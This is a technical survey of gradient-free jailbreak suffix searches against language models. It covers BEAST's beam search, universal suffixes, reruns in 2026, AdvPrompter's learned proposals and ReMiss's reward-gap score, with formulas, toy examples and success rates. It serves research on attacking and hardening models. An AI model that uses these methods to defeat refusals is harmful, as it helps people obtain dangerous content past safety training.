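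Drawing from the model's own distribution makes suffixes more readable, and it may also help the search, because good solutions may be easier to reach from text the model finds probable. Cardoso and colleagues, who search for texts that strongly activate particular features inside a model, report a result that fits this idea. They started GCG from two prompts, one written by a language model and the other a string of random tokens, and the written text led to the better result in 62% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, since they tested only one prompt of each kind and had picked the two as the best and worst of six.

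### What width, branching factor and length control

After the first draw, each of the remaining $L - 1$ steps scores $k_1 \times k_2$ candidates, so the whole search takes

$$(L-1)\,k_1 k_2$$

scorings. Sadasivan and colleagues set $k_1 = k_2$ for simplicity and used several values. At length 40 the totals are as follows.

| Width and branching factor | Candidates per step | Scorings in total |
|---|---|---|
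| 3 | 9 | 351 |
| 7 | 49 | 1,911 |
| 9 | 81 | 3,159 |
| 15 | 225 | 8,775 |

The last row is the standard setting, which scores $39 \times 225 = 8{,}775$ suffixes. A full GCG run scores $500 \times 512 = 256{,}000$, about 29 times as many, and also computes 500 gradients. AutoDAN needs 2,048 scorings per token, so a 40-token suffix would take nearly 82,000.

A wider beam protects against a misleading loss, since a partial suffix that ranks tenth survives at width 15 but not at width 9. The branching factor affects readability and also sets how harsh the selection is, because one candidate in $k_2$ survives each step. With a width of 225 and a branching factor of 1, the search would still score 225 candidates per step, but it would keep them all. The loss would have no influence on how the suffixes grew, and the search would amount to writing 225 random continuations and picking the best at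 the end. A width of 1 and a branching factor of 225 would give a greedy search much like AutoDAN's. The paper doesn't test uneven splits, so 15 by 15 is a reasonable compromise rather than a proven optimum.

A longer suffix gives the search more chances to lower the loss, but the number of scorings grows in proportion to its length. Doubling both the width and the branching factor quadruples that number, so under a time limit, a wider search has to produce a shorter suffix. When Sadasivan and colleagues attacked the larger Vicuna-13B with one minute of computing time per request, they reduced both settings from 15 to 9 because at 15 the program could not add enough tokens in that time. This cut the candidates per step from 225 to 81, so the same number of scorings produces a suffix almost three times as long.

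BEAST stops once the suffixes reach length $L$ and cannot use any remaining computing time, whereas GCG can keep swapping tokens for as long as the user likes.

### A small tree in which the best suffix gets lost

This example uses a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and suffixes of one or two tokens. To isolate the effect of beam width, the program tries every token at each step instead of drawing at random, and it also scores the one-token suffixes. The table lists the loss of all twelve suffixes.

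| First token | Loss on its own | Followed by a | Followed by b | Followed by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| b | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| c | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

With a width of one, the program keeps "a", which has the lowest loss of the three single tokens. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac" and ends with "ab", which has a loss of 1.8. With a width of two, it keeps "a" and "b", tries six continuations, and ends with "ba" at 1.2. The best suffix is "ca" at 0.4, but neither search scores it because both discarded "c" after the first step. Since the loss is a negative log-probability, the target string has a probability of 17% after "ab", 30% after "ba" and 67% after "ca".

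Like "lamp" in the earlier example, "c" looks like a poor start until the right token follows it.

A width of three would find "ca", but only because it keeps all the single-token suffixes and so tries every two-token suffix. To guarantee finding the best two-token suffix for Llama 2 in the same way, beam search would need a width of 32,000, the size of the model's vocabulary.

A wider beam usually does better, as it does here, but it can do worse. Suppose "bc" had a loss of 1.5 instead of 2.0. After two tokens, a beam of width two would then keep "ba" and "bc" and drop "ab". If the best three-token suffix began with "ab", the search with a width of one could find it and the wider search could not. Both remaining candidates would also begin with "b", so the second place in the beam would no longer protect against a bad first token. The same can happen in BEAST, where all 15 candidates kept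 could come from a single early token.

BEAST's unscored first draw helps in this tree. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "b" 0.3 and "c" 0.2. With a width of two, the program draws two different tokens, and "c" is one of them 49% of the time. Because the program doesn't score single tokens, it cannot reject "c" for its high loss. If it then tries all three continuations, it finds "ca" in about half of all runs, whereas the search that scored every first token never finds it. From the second token onwards, the program can reject partial suffixes for their high loss. With a branching factor of only two, it might also keep "c" but never try "a" after it.

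### How beam search in translation differs

Beam search was a standard tool in machine translation long before anyone used it to find suffixes. A translation program writes one word at a time and looks for the translation with the highest probability. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, works through a search with a width of two. The program scores every possible first word, keeps the best two, scores every continuation of those, and again keeps the best two. BEAST uses nearly the same procedure, but its scores behave very differently.

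The score of a translation is a sum of log-probabilities, one for each word. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y_1, \dots, y_t$,

$$\text{score}(y_1,\dots,y_t) = \text{score}(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) + \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The final score therefore includes the score of each partial translation along the way. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *Best-First Beam Search*, call such a score monotonic, because adding a word can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and use this property to skip partial translations that are certain to fall out of the beam. Their program gives the same result as ordinary beam search and runs about ten times faster at a beam width of 500.

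A suffix's loss can fall or rise as tokens are added. In the tree, adding a token to "b" could lower the loss from 2.2 to 1.2 or raise it to 2.5. BEAST therefore cannot use Meister and colleagues' shortcut.

The difference also explains why BEAST has to draw tokens at random. In translation, one pass over a partial text gives the probability of every possible next word, and the score is computed from those probabilities. A beam width of 15 therefore takes 15 passes per step, however large the vocabulary is. In a suffix search, the program can compute the loss after a new token only by running the model with that token in place. Trying all of Llama 2's vocabulary at a width of 15 would take 480,000 passes for every token added, compared with 225 in BEAST.

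Sadasivan and colleagues note that BEAST becomes ordinary beam search when its score is the probability of the text itself. They used this score in a privacy test, where they ran BEAST to find continuations that make the whole prompt as probable as possible.

Even with well-behaved scores, beam search in translation often misses the highest-scoring translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program guaranteed to find it. The program drops a partial translation only when its score has fallen below that of a complete one already found. On a test of 2,169 sentences, greedy search missed the highest-scoring translation for 74% of them, beam search with a width of 10 for 58%, and beam search with a width of 100 for 54%. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 reduced the misses by only four percentage points and made the search ten times slower.

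Nobody can run the same check on BEAST, since there is no safe rule for dropping a suffix, so how often it misses the best 40-token suffix is unknown. It presumably almost always does, because it makes only 8,775 scorings and there are about $10^{180}$ possible suffixes. This matters less than it might seem, because an attack only needs a suffix that works.

Stahlberg and Byrne also found that the highest-scoring translation was often useless. For 52% of the sentences it was empty. Every added word lowers the score, so an empty translation can score highest, and beam search produced good translations partly because it failed to find the highest-scoring ones. Suffix search has no such bias toward short texts, because the target string has the same number of tokens whatever the length of the suffix. The program can therefore compare a suffix of 9 tokens fairly with one of 40, as step 5 of the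 algorithm requires. But the suffix with the lowest loss may still be useless, since the loss is only a stand-in for a harmful reply.

### Restarts and repairs

Because BEAST draws at random, a second run can take a different path. In the three-token tree, one run with a width of two finds "ca" 49% of the time, and at least one of two independent runs finds it 74% of the time. Restarting can also use computing time that a single run would leave over. The original program performs one beam search per request, while the version in *Claudini* performs several and keeps the best result. A single beam of the same total width might fill up with near-copies of one suffix, but candidates in separate runs cannot displace each other.

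Another remedy is to let the program change tokens after writing them. Cardoso and colleagues built a method that does this, called ADAPT, for their work on features inside Google's Gemma 2 2B. It first uses beam search to extend three groups of partial texts that do not compete with each other. It then improves the results by swapping tokens, choosing some replacements with GCG's gradient estimate and drawing others from the model's own distribution.

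The comparison of BEAST, GCG and ADAPT covered 486 features, with BEAST at a width of 128 and a branching factor of 32. GCG found a text with a stronger activation than BEAST's on 56% of the features, and BEAST did better on the other 44%. GCG and BEAST tended to fail on different features, which suggests that each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. ADAPT beat BEAST on 84% of the features and GCG on 70%.

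These results don't carry over directly to suffixes that overcome refusals. Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token of the text, which changes position each time the search appends something. If a feature responds only to one word, a search that can only append may repeat that word instead of improving the words before it. They therefore also let the beam search insert tokens in the middle of the text. BEAST doesn't have this problem because it always measures the loss at the start of the reply. But in both settings, a search that can only append can't repair an early token.

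### One suffix for many requests

A universal suffix has to work after requests that have little in common, and the natural next word may differ from one request to another. Sadasivan and colleagues handle this by combining the model's predictions before the draw. For each partial suffix $s$ in the beam, the program runs the model once on each of the $n$ requests $r_1, \dots, r_n$ followed by $s$. Each run gives every token $v$ a logit $z_i(v)$, the raw score that the model turns into a probability by a function called softmax. The program adds the $n$ logits for each token and applies softmax to the sums:

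$$q(v) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i z_i(v)\right)}{\sum_u \exp\left(\sum_i z_i(u)\right)}.$$

It then draws $k_2$ different tokens from $q$. A logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, so adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities:

$$q(v) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(v \mid r_i, s).$$

Multiplying favours tokens that are plausible after every request. Here is a case with two requests and three possible tokens.

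| Token | Probability after request 1 | Probability after request 2 | Average | Combined by summing logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| now | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| kettle | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Averaging would give "kettle" a fair chance of being selected even though the word makes almost no sense after the second request, whereas summing the logits nearly rules it out.

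The sum also exaggerates differences on which the requests agree. If a token is twice as probable as another after each of ten requests, it becomes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as probable in the combined distribution. A single draw would almost always give the same token. Because BEAST draws 15 different tokens, the effect is milder, and the draw comes close to taking the 15 tokens with the highest sums. Dividing each sum by the number of requests would remove the exaggeration, but BEAST as published doesn't do this.

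Scoring works as before, except that the program adds up the losses over all the requests and keeps the $k_1$ candidates with the lowest totals. Here, BEAST's use of perplexity rather than its logarithm can change the ranking. Suppose one suffix gives the target strings of two requests a perplexity of 2.7 each, and another gives 1.2 and 5.5. The totals are 5.4 and 6.7, so the program ranks the first suffix higher. If it added the logarithms instead, the totals would be 1.99 and 1.89, and the second would rank higher. Summing perplexities thus penalises a suffix heavily for failing on one request, which is useful when it is meant to work on all of them. But a single very resistant request can dominate the total and so determine the direction of the whole search.

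Combining the predictions keeps the number of candidates at 225 per step, however many requests there are. Drawing 15 tokens separately for each of ten requests could produce up to 2,250. The program must still score each candidate on every request, so a search over ten requests takes 87,750 scorings, compared with 8,775 for one request.

Sadasivan and colleagues made two such suffixes, each from ten AdvBench requests, and tested them on 80 others. The suffixes worked on most of these for both Vicuna models. As in AutoDAN, the program uses all the requests from the first token onwards, because it never revisits a token.

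## What the beam search experiments measured, and later reruns

In the main BEAST experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues gave the search one or two minutes of computing time per request. Within one minute it found a working suffix for 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B but only 9% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They defined success generously, and the time limit favoured fast methods. In 2026 two other groups ran BEAST on newer models and used language models to judge the replies.

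### The 2024 experiment

Sadasivan and colleagues compared BEAST with AutoDAN (Zhu), AutoDAN (Liu) and PAIR on the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, using seven open chat models and a single Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. AutoDAN (Liu), the genetic method, starts from human-written jailbreak prompts and recombines them. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using the target model's refusals as feedback. AutoDAN (Liu) and PAIR also sent queries to GPT-4, so running them took money as well as computing time.

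The table gives success rates in percent. "Best rival" is the highest rate among the three other methods.

| Model | No suffix | BEAST, 1 minute | Best rival, 1 minute | BEAST, 2 minutes | Best rival, 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 46 | 96 | 56 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 44 | 93 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 68 | 87 | 82 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
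| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results on the last three models are almost useless for judging the search, because those models complied with 93% to 99% of the requests without any suffix. The main evidence for BEAST comes from the two Vicuna models, where it raised success from almost nothing to over 80% in a minute and nearly doubled the success rate of the best competing method. Mistral-7B already complied with 43% of the plain requests, and BEAST's lead there shrank from 15 percentage points after one minute to 5 after two.

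The other methods' success rates are probably less precise than BEAST's. They are all even percentages, as they would be in a test on 50 requests, and the price Sadasivan and colleagues quote for AutoDAN (Liu), $10.25, is for the first 50 requests. If the samples were that small, chance could easily explain the 5-point lead on Mistral or the 9% against 2% on Llama 2, but not the gap on Vicuna-7B.

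### Width, time and suffix length

On Vicuna-7B, a search with width and branching factor of 3 succeeded on 66% of the requests in 10 seconds, using 351 scorings. With both set to 15, the search succeeded on 98% in 2.65 minutes, using 25 times as many scorings.

The 32-point gain could come partly from width and partly from trying more suffixes. About 16 narrow searches fit into the time of one wide search, but the experiment did not include restarts, so it isn't clear how much width itself contributed. Requests differ in difficulty; if they were all equally hard, a few restarts would be enough for the narrow search to catch up.

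The one-minute results come from unfinished searches. A 40-token search at width 15 takes 2.65 minutes, so at a steady pace one minute is enough for about 15 tokens and two minutes for about 30. Success on Vicuna-7B was 89% after one minute, 96% after two and 98% after the full search, so most of the effect came from roughly the first 15 tokens.

### What counted as a success

For each suffix, Sadasivan and colleagues sampled five replies from the target model. They counted the attack as a success if at least one reply contained none of 28 refusal phrases.

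Allowing five tries raises the success rate. If a single reply got past this check with the same probability $q$ for every request to Vicuna-7B, the one-minute result of 89% would mean that $1-(1-q)^5 = 0.89$, so $q = 0.36$. If instead the suffix worked every time for 89 requests and never for the other 11, the average success rate for single replies would be 89%. The reported 89% is therefore compatible with any single-reply average between 36% and 89%, and Llama 2's 9% with any between 2% and 9%.

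The rule makes some sense as a measure of risk, since an attacker can send the same prompt five times. It alone can't explain the results on the Vicuna models, because requests without a suffix scored only 7% and 1%. But it makes BEAST's rates look higher than those from studies that sample one reply, so the two aren't directly comparable.

The phrase check also introduces errors. In the only successful attack on Llama 2 that Sadasivan and colleagues print, the request was for fake news, the suffix recast it as an April Fools' joke, and the model wrote an obvious spoof involving aliens. The check counts this reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, but the spoof would be of little use to anyone trying to deceive voters.

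To test the phrase check, Sadasivan and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Five workers judged each of 50 prompts, shown with its suffix from the widest search and a reply from Vicuna-7B. They judged that the model had given the requested information 96% of the time, close to the 98% from the phrase check. This is good evidence that most of the Vicuna successes were real answers. It's still unclear how often a single reply would succeed, because the researchers don't explain how they chose which of the five replies to show. The workers didn't judge replies from Llama 2 or Mistral.

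Sadasivan and colleagues also told workers on the survey form to ignore "the gibberish suffix" at the end of the prompt, though elsewhere they list readable prompts as one of BEAST's advantages. The suffixes are closer to ordinary text than GCG's, but many of the printed examples turn into broken sentences. BEAST reached 70% on Vicuna-7B even with a perplexity filter in place.

### Short budgets and the missing GCG comparison

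A time limit of one or two minutes suits a method designed to finish that quickly. Sadasivan and colleagues also ran the four methods on Vicuna-7B without a time limit.

| Method | 1 minute | 2 minutes | No limit | Time with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 89% | 96% | 98% | 2.65 minutes |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 10% | 24% | 100% | 2.87 minutes |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 20% | 32% | 70% | 66 minutes |
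| PAIR | 46% | 56% | 56% | 1.07 minutes |

AutoDAN (Liu) did very poorly with a two-minute limit, but with no limit it succeeded on every request and took only 13 seconds longer than BEAST. A slightly longer time limit could have removed most of BEAST's lead. Unlike BEAST, AutoDAN (Liu) needs GPT-4 and has the advantage of starting from jailbreak prompts that people had already written.

Sadasivan and colleagues limited PAIR to three parallel attempts of five rounds each, or at most 15 rewrites per request. Its success rate stopped rising at 56% because it ran out of rewrites, not time. That figure is for a small allowance, and a larger one might well have raised it.

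These results do not include GCG, the most obvious rival. In the preprint, Sadasivan and colleagues describe GCG but do not run it, and they chose AutoDAN (Zhu) to represent gradient-based methods. In the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in July 2024, they again compare BEAST with a gradient-based method that takes over an hour to reach 70%. Those figures are for AutoDAN (Zhu), so the abstract does not compare BEAST with GCG either.

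Under a one-minute limit, GCG would almost certainly lose to BEAST, because it would complete only about 14 of its usual 500 steps at the 4.4 seconds per step that Zhu and colleagues measured on an A100. Comparing full runs is more useful. BEAST's 98% success rate on Vicuna-7B in under three minutes is about as good as GCG's 99%, which took Paulus and colleagues at least 20 minutes per request, although the judges and hardware differed.

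On Llama 2, however, GCG may be more effective than BEAST. Full GCG runs reached success rates of 56% or 24%, depending on who ran them, while BEAST reached 12% after two minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge the low rate on Llama 2 as a limitation. They report no Llama 2 results for a finished 40-token search or a wider beam, so it is unclear whether BEAST was too weak for this model or was stopped too early.

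### Universal suffixes and other uses

With a beam width of 15, BEAST's universal suffixes worked on an average of 84% of unseen requests for Vicuna-7B and 68% for Vicuna-13B. On the requests used in the search, the rates were 11 and 12 points higher, at 95% and 80%. When Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the width to 10, the rates on unseen requests fell to 79% and 48%. The drop was larger for Vicuna-13B, but each setting had only two suffixes, so one lucky search could account for part of the difference.

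BEAST's result on Vicuna-7B is similar to AutoDAN (Zhu)'s 78% to 88%, though the any-of-five rule probably gives BEAST an advantage in that comparison. The conference version adds suffixes meant to work on several models, and some of these suffixes transferred to GPT-4-Turbo.

Sadasivan and colleagues also used the same search for two purposes unrelated to refusals. The first was to provoke false answers, for which they changed the loss to favour suffixes that lead the model to produce high-perplexity output. They tested this on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Human raters judged 37% of Vicuna-7B's answers wrong without a suffix and 52% wrong with one. For Llama 2, the share rose from 41% to 53%. Random text of the same length might also confuse a model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the search.

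The other use was membership inference, the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Sadasivan and colleagues expected BEAST to find a low-perplexity continuation more easily for a text the model had seen. Adding the search to two existing tests raised their average scores over seven models from 58.6 to 59.9 and from 56.4 to 59.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Gains this small are weak evidence with only 100 texts, and for Llama 2 the score on one of the tests fell from 69.7 to 58.3.

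### A 2026 rerun at the original settings

The closest thing to an independent repetition comes from a study of a different attack, which changes only how software splits a request into tokens, not its text. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained models to respond the same way however the prompt is split, then used BEAST to test whether this training also helped against suffixes.

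Wolf and colleagues ran the original BEAST code with its published settings on 200 AdvBench requests, searching separately against each model. For each request, they generated one reply with greedy decoding and three by sampling, then used the language model Llama-Guard-3-8B to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Their sampled rate is the share of all sampled replies classified as unsafe, so a request with one unsafe reply out of three counts as a third of a success.

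These are the results in percent for the models before the new training.

| Model | No suffix, greedy | BEAST, greedy | BEAST, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 41.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0 | 46.5 | 40.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0 | 65.5 | 54.3 |

All three models refused nearly every request without a suffix, so the suffixes made a large difference. The sampled rates also allow a rough comparison with the 2024 results. The full search against Vicuna-7B had a 98% success rate under the any-of-five rule, which implies an average of between 54% and 98% for single replies. The newer models are at or somewhat below the bottom of that range. They look far less resistant than Llama 2, whose 12% success rate after two minutes of search implies at most 12% for single replies.

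The judge probably makes the new rates too high. Wolf and colleagues labelled 56 replies that Llama-Guard had flagged as unsafe, and only 39 (70%) gave harmful help. If the same held for the replies to BEAST's suffixes, the greedy rates would fall to between 29% and 46%. This correction is approximate, because one person did the labelling and the replies came from an earlier round of the experiments. Even so, the corrected rates are many times higher than those without a suffix. The rerun supports the basic finding of 2024 that a beam search without gradients can get past the refusals of several small models with ordinary safety training.

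Wolf and colleagues then repeated the search against the models they had trained. One kind of training matched the model's output probabilities across different ways of splitting a prompt into tokens, and another matched its internal activations at the end of the prompt. Both made the models much more resistant to the token-splitting attack, but their effects on BEAST were very different, as these greedy success rates show.

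| Model | Before training | Matching outputs | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

Training that protects against one attack can thus make a model more vulnerable to another. Matching activations lowered BEAST's success on all three models, but it also lowered Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 74.5% to about 20%.

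The Gemma result also depends on how Wolf and colleagues counted degenerate text, such as one token repeated over and over. After this training, 41% of the model's greedy replies to BEAST were degenerate. Llama-Guard flagged most such text as unsafe although it contained nothing harmful, so the researchers did not count it as a success. If they had accepted Llama-Guard's labels, BEAST's success rate would have been 64.0% instead of 24.5%, and the training would have appeared to make Gemma easier to attack.

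### A smaller search as a test of safety training

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used BEAST to compare two ways of teaching a model to refuse. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, then trained each on about 7,400 pairs of replies, one safe and one unsafe. The standard method presents the pairs in random order, while theirs moves from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages.

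Their BEAST search was much smaller than the original. With a width of 8, a branching factor of 12 and 30 tokens, it scored about 2,800 candidates, just under a third of the usual number. It also used the same generic compliant opening as the target string for every request, so the target lacked the restated request that guards against a change of subject. The test covered 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

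BEAST succeeded less often after the staged training on all three models. It was one of three attacks that ran a new search against each trained model, along with PAIR and a random search for suffixes that uses the model's probabilities. The numbers below are averages of the success rates that Kumar and colleagues report for these three attacks.

| Model | Standard training | Staged training |
|---|---|---|
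| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49% | 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34% | 9% |

It is hard to say how much of this success the attacks caused, because Kumar and colleagues report no rate for the same 40 requests without an attack. On AdvBench, Qwen3-8B with standard training gave harmful replies to 46% of plain requests, so some of its failures under attack may have needed no suffix. The corresponding figure for Yi-1.5-9B was only 2%, so its 34% under attack is much clearer evidence that the attacks worked.

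Kumar and colleagues checked their judge more carefully than most. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies, and 13 of the 14 disagreements were replies that people labeled harmful and the judge did not. But all 200 replies were to requests without an attack, so the check doesn't cover the confused or off-topic replies that suffixes can produce. The reported spread between runs comes only from training each model three times. They ran each attack once per trained model, so their figures don't show how much BEAST's results vary with its random draws.

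This experiment is better evidence about the two training methods than about BEAST. The models had lost their original refusals and relearned them from a small data set, so their weaknesses may differ from those of the released versions. Neither 2026 study repeated the time-limited test or the equal-time comparison with AutoDAN (Zhu), AutoDAN (Liu) and PAIR, so the claim that BEAST is the fastest of the four still depends on the original experiment.

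### BEAST in a testing tool

Developers can also run BEAST through garak, an open-source program that tests language models for known weaknesses. Garak includes both BEAST and GCG searches, but they are off by default. The only suffix test on by default sends a stored set of GCG suffixes. A model can pass that test simply because those particular suffixes don't work on it, so testing how it withstands a new search requires turning one on.

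## From April 2024: learned token proposals and other ways to score a beam

BEAST draws candidate tokens from the target model's predictions and ranks suffixes by the loss on a fixed target string. However, the tokens the model rates as likely are not necessarily the ones that weaken its refusals, and a low loss is only a rough sign that a suffix works. AdvPrompter, published in April 2024, takes its candidates from a second model that learns from earlier searches. ReMiss, from June 2024, replaces the loss. Other researchers trained models that write suffixes for a new request without any search. This makes each attack fast but moves most of the computation to an earlier stage.

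### AdvPrompter: a second model that proposes tokens

Paulus and colleagues fine-tune the base version of Llama-2-7B to write a suffix for any request, and they call the resulting model AdvPrompter. Its training alternates between two stages.

1. A beam search looks for a suffix for each request in a batch. It draws candidate tokens from AdvPrompter and scores them on the target model.
2. The program fine-tunes AdvPrompter on the suffixes found so far, favouring those that worked and had a low loss, so that it gives them a higher probability.

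The next search draws from better proposals and tends to find better suffixes, which become new training examples. At first the searches did worse than AutoDAN (Zhu), but later in training they matched or beat it with far fewer candidates. The search has a beam width of 4, tries 48 tokens for each partial suffix and stops when the suffixes reach 30 tokens, which comes to 5,616 scorings per request.

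Another test better shows how much the proposals matter. Paulus and colleagues kept AutoDAN's search but replaced its gradient-based shortlist with tokens from a trained AdvPrompter. On 20 requests, the modified search succeeded about as often as the original or more often, and ran roughly ten times faster. It used 48 candidates per round instead of 512, and one or two rounds per token instead of four.

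AdvPrompter's score also differs from BEAST's. It includes a penalty for suffixes that the untrained Llama-2-7B finds improbable, and it divides the loss on the $i$th target token by $i$:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{1}{i}\,\log p(t_i \mid r, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The first token of the reply therefore counts most. In the first "tea is ready" example, suffix B had a lower unweighted loss than suffix A, although it rarely produced the first token. With these weights, the loss is 1.82 for suffix A and 2.57 for suffix B, so the search ranks A higher.

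### Random selection of beams

BEAST always keeps the candidates with the lowest losses. AdvPrompter draws its survivors at random, with probabilities that fall as the score $\mathcal{L}$ rises:

$$P(\text{draw } s) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}(s)}{\tau}\right).$$

A higher temperature $\tau$ leaves more to chance. Paulus and colleagues set it to 0.6.

In the earlier three-token tree, a beam of width two discarded c, the start of the best suffix, because its loss was 3.0, against 2.0 for a and 2.2 for b. If the search instead samples survivors at a temperature of 0.6, a single draw picks a 52% of the time, b 38% and c 10%. Drawing two different survivors keeps c 27% of the time.

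AdvPrompter's search can also lose its best candidate, because it returns the best suffix in the final beam. BEAST instead stores the best suffix from all earlier steps.

The effect of chance depends on the scale of the scores. ReMiss uses the same temperature but multiplies the target model's log-probabilities by at least 50. If one of two otherwise equal candidates makes the target string 10% more probable, a draw is then about 3,000 times as likely to pick it, so chance matters only between near ties. Paulus and colleagues reported an improvement over greedy search that combines the effects of beam width and randomness.

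### What AdvPrompter achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter on 312 AdvBench requests and tested it on 104 others. They compared it with universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN (Zhu), which also need no new search for each new request. Each cell gives the percentage of requests for which a single suffix succeeded, then the percentage for which at least one of ten did.

| Target model | AdvPrompter | GCG | AutoDAN (Zhu) |
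|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33 / 88 | 37 / 83 | 63 / 85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20 / 68 | 29 / 81 | 23 / 78 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 96 | 46 / 99 | 52 / 87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 / 8 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |

AdvPrompter is not clearly more successful than the older methods here, but it produces each further suffix in one or two seconds, whereas each further universal suffix takes about six hours of search. The success rates come from checking for refusal phrases. With GPT-4 as the judge, AdvPrompter's ten-try rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 88% to 73%, and the other two methods' rates fell by a similar amount.

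On Llama 2, Paulus and colleagues raised AdvPrompter's one-try success rate from 1% to 13%, and its ten-try rate from 8% to 46%, by first training it on suffixes found against Vicuna-13B. This extra training changed little on the other models. It probably helped on Llama 2 because untrained proposals almost never work against a resistant model, so the early searches produce little worth learning from.

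Training took about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs for a target with 7 billion parameters. It uses 5,616 scorings for each of 312 requests and repeats this ten times, for a total of about 17.5 million scorings, the same number as 2,000 full BEAST searches. For a few hundred requests to one model, running BEAST on each request would take fewer scorings.

Paulus and colleagues also used AdvPrompter to make target models more resistant to attack. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B to refuse 2,000 of the generated prompts, and the success rate within six tries fell from 82% to 4%. But when they trained AdvPrompter further against the fine-tuned models, its success rate was still about a third of what it had been against the originals. Testing only with the earlier version of AdvPrompter would have greatly overstated the improvement.

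### ReMiss: a score based on what safety training changed

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, start from a standard mathematical account of fine-tuning. Let $x$ be the whole prompt, and let $R(x,y)$ be a reward that is high for replies the developers want. Training looks for the model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

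Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the version before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Now define

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which is largest when $p = p^*$. Solving for the reward gives

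$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

A trained model and its reference therefore determine an implied reward for any reply, apart from the term with $Z(x)$. That term is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible replies, and it changes whenever the search changes the suffix. But it is the same for any two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a refusal $u$ and the target string $t$, dropping the constant $\beta$ leaves the reward gap

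$$\Delta(s) = \log \frac{p(u \mid r, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(u \mid r, s)} - \log \frac{p(t \mid r, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid r, s)}.$$

The gap is normally positive because safety training favoured refusal. A negative gap means that, for this prompt, training favoured the compliant opening over the refusal. ReMiss searches for suffixes that minimise the gap. It sets $u$ to a reply that the target model gave to the request without a suffix.

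Rearranging the terms shows what the gap adds to the usual loss:

$$\Delta(s) = -\log p(t \mid r, s) + \log p(u \mid r, s) + \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(t \mid r, s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(u \mid r, s)}.$$

The first term is the familiar loss. The second rewards suffixes that make the refusal less likely. The third lowers the ranking of suffixes that would have made the target string more likely even before safety training.

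Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the target string is "tea is ready" and the refusal is "no tea today".

| Suffix | Target string | Refusal | Target string, reference | Refusal, reference | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 1.79 |
| autumn | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.53 | −1.39 |
| ladder | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1.83 | 1.61 |

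The loss ranks "copper" above "autumn", although the model refuses 60% of the time after "copper". The gap corrects this. But it also ranks "ladder" far below "autumn", even though the target string is twice as probable after "ladder" as after "autumn", and still four times as probable as the refusal. The gap measures how far a prompt reverses the effect of training, which is not quite how well an attack works.

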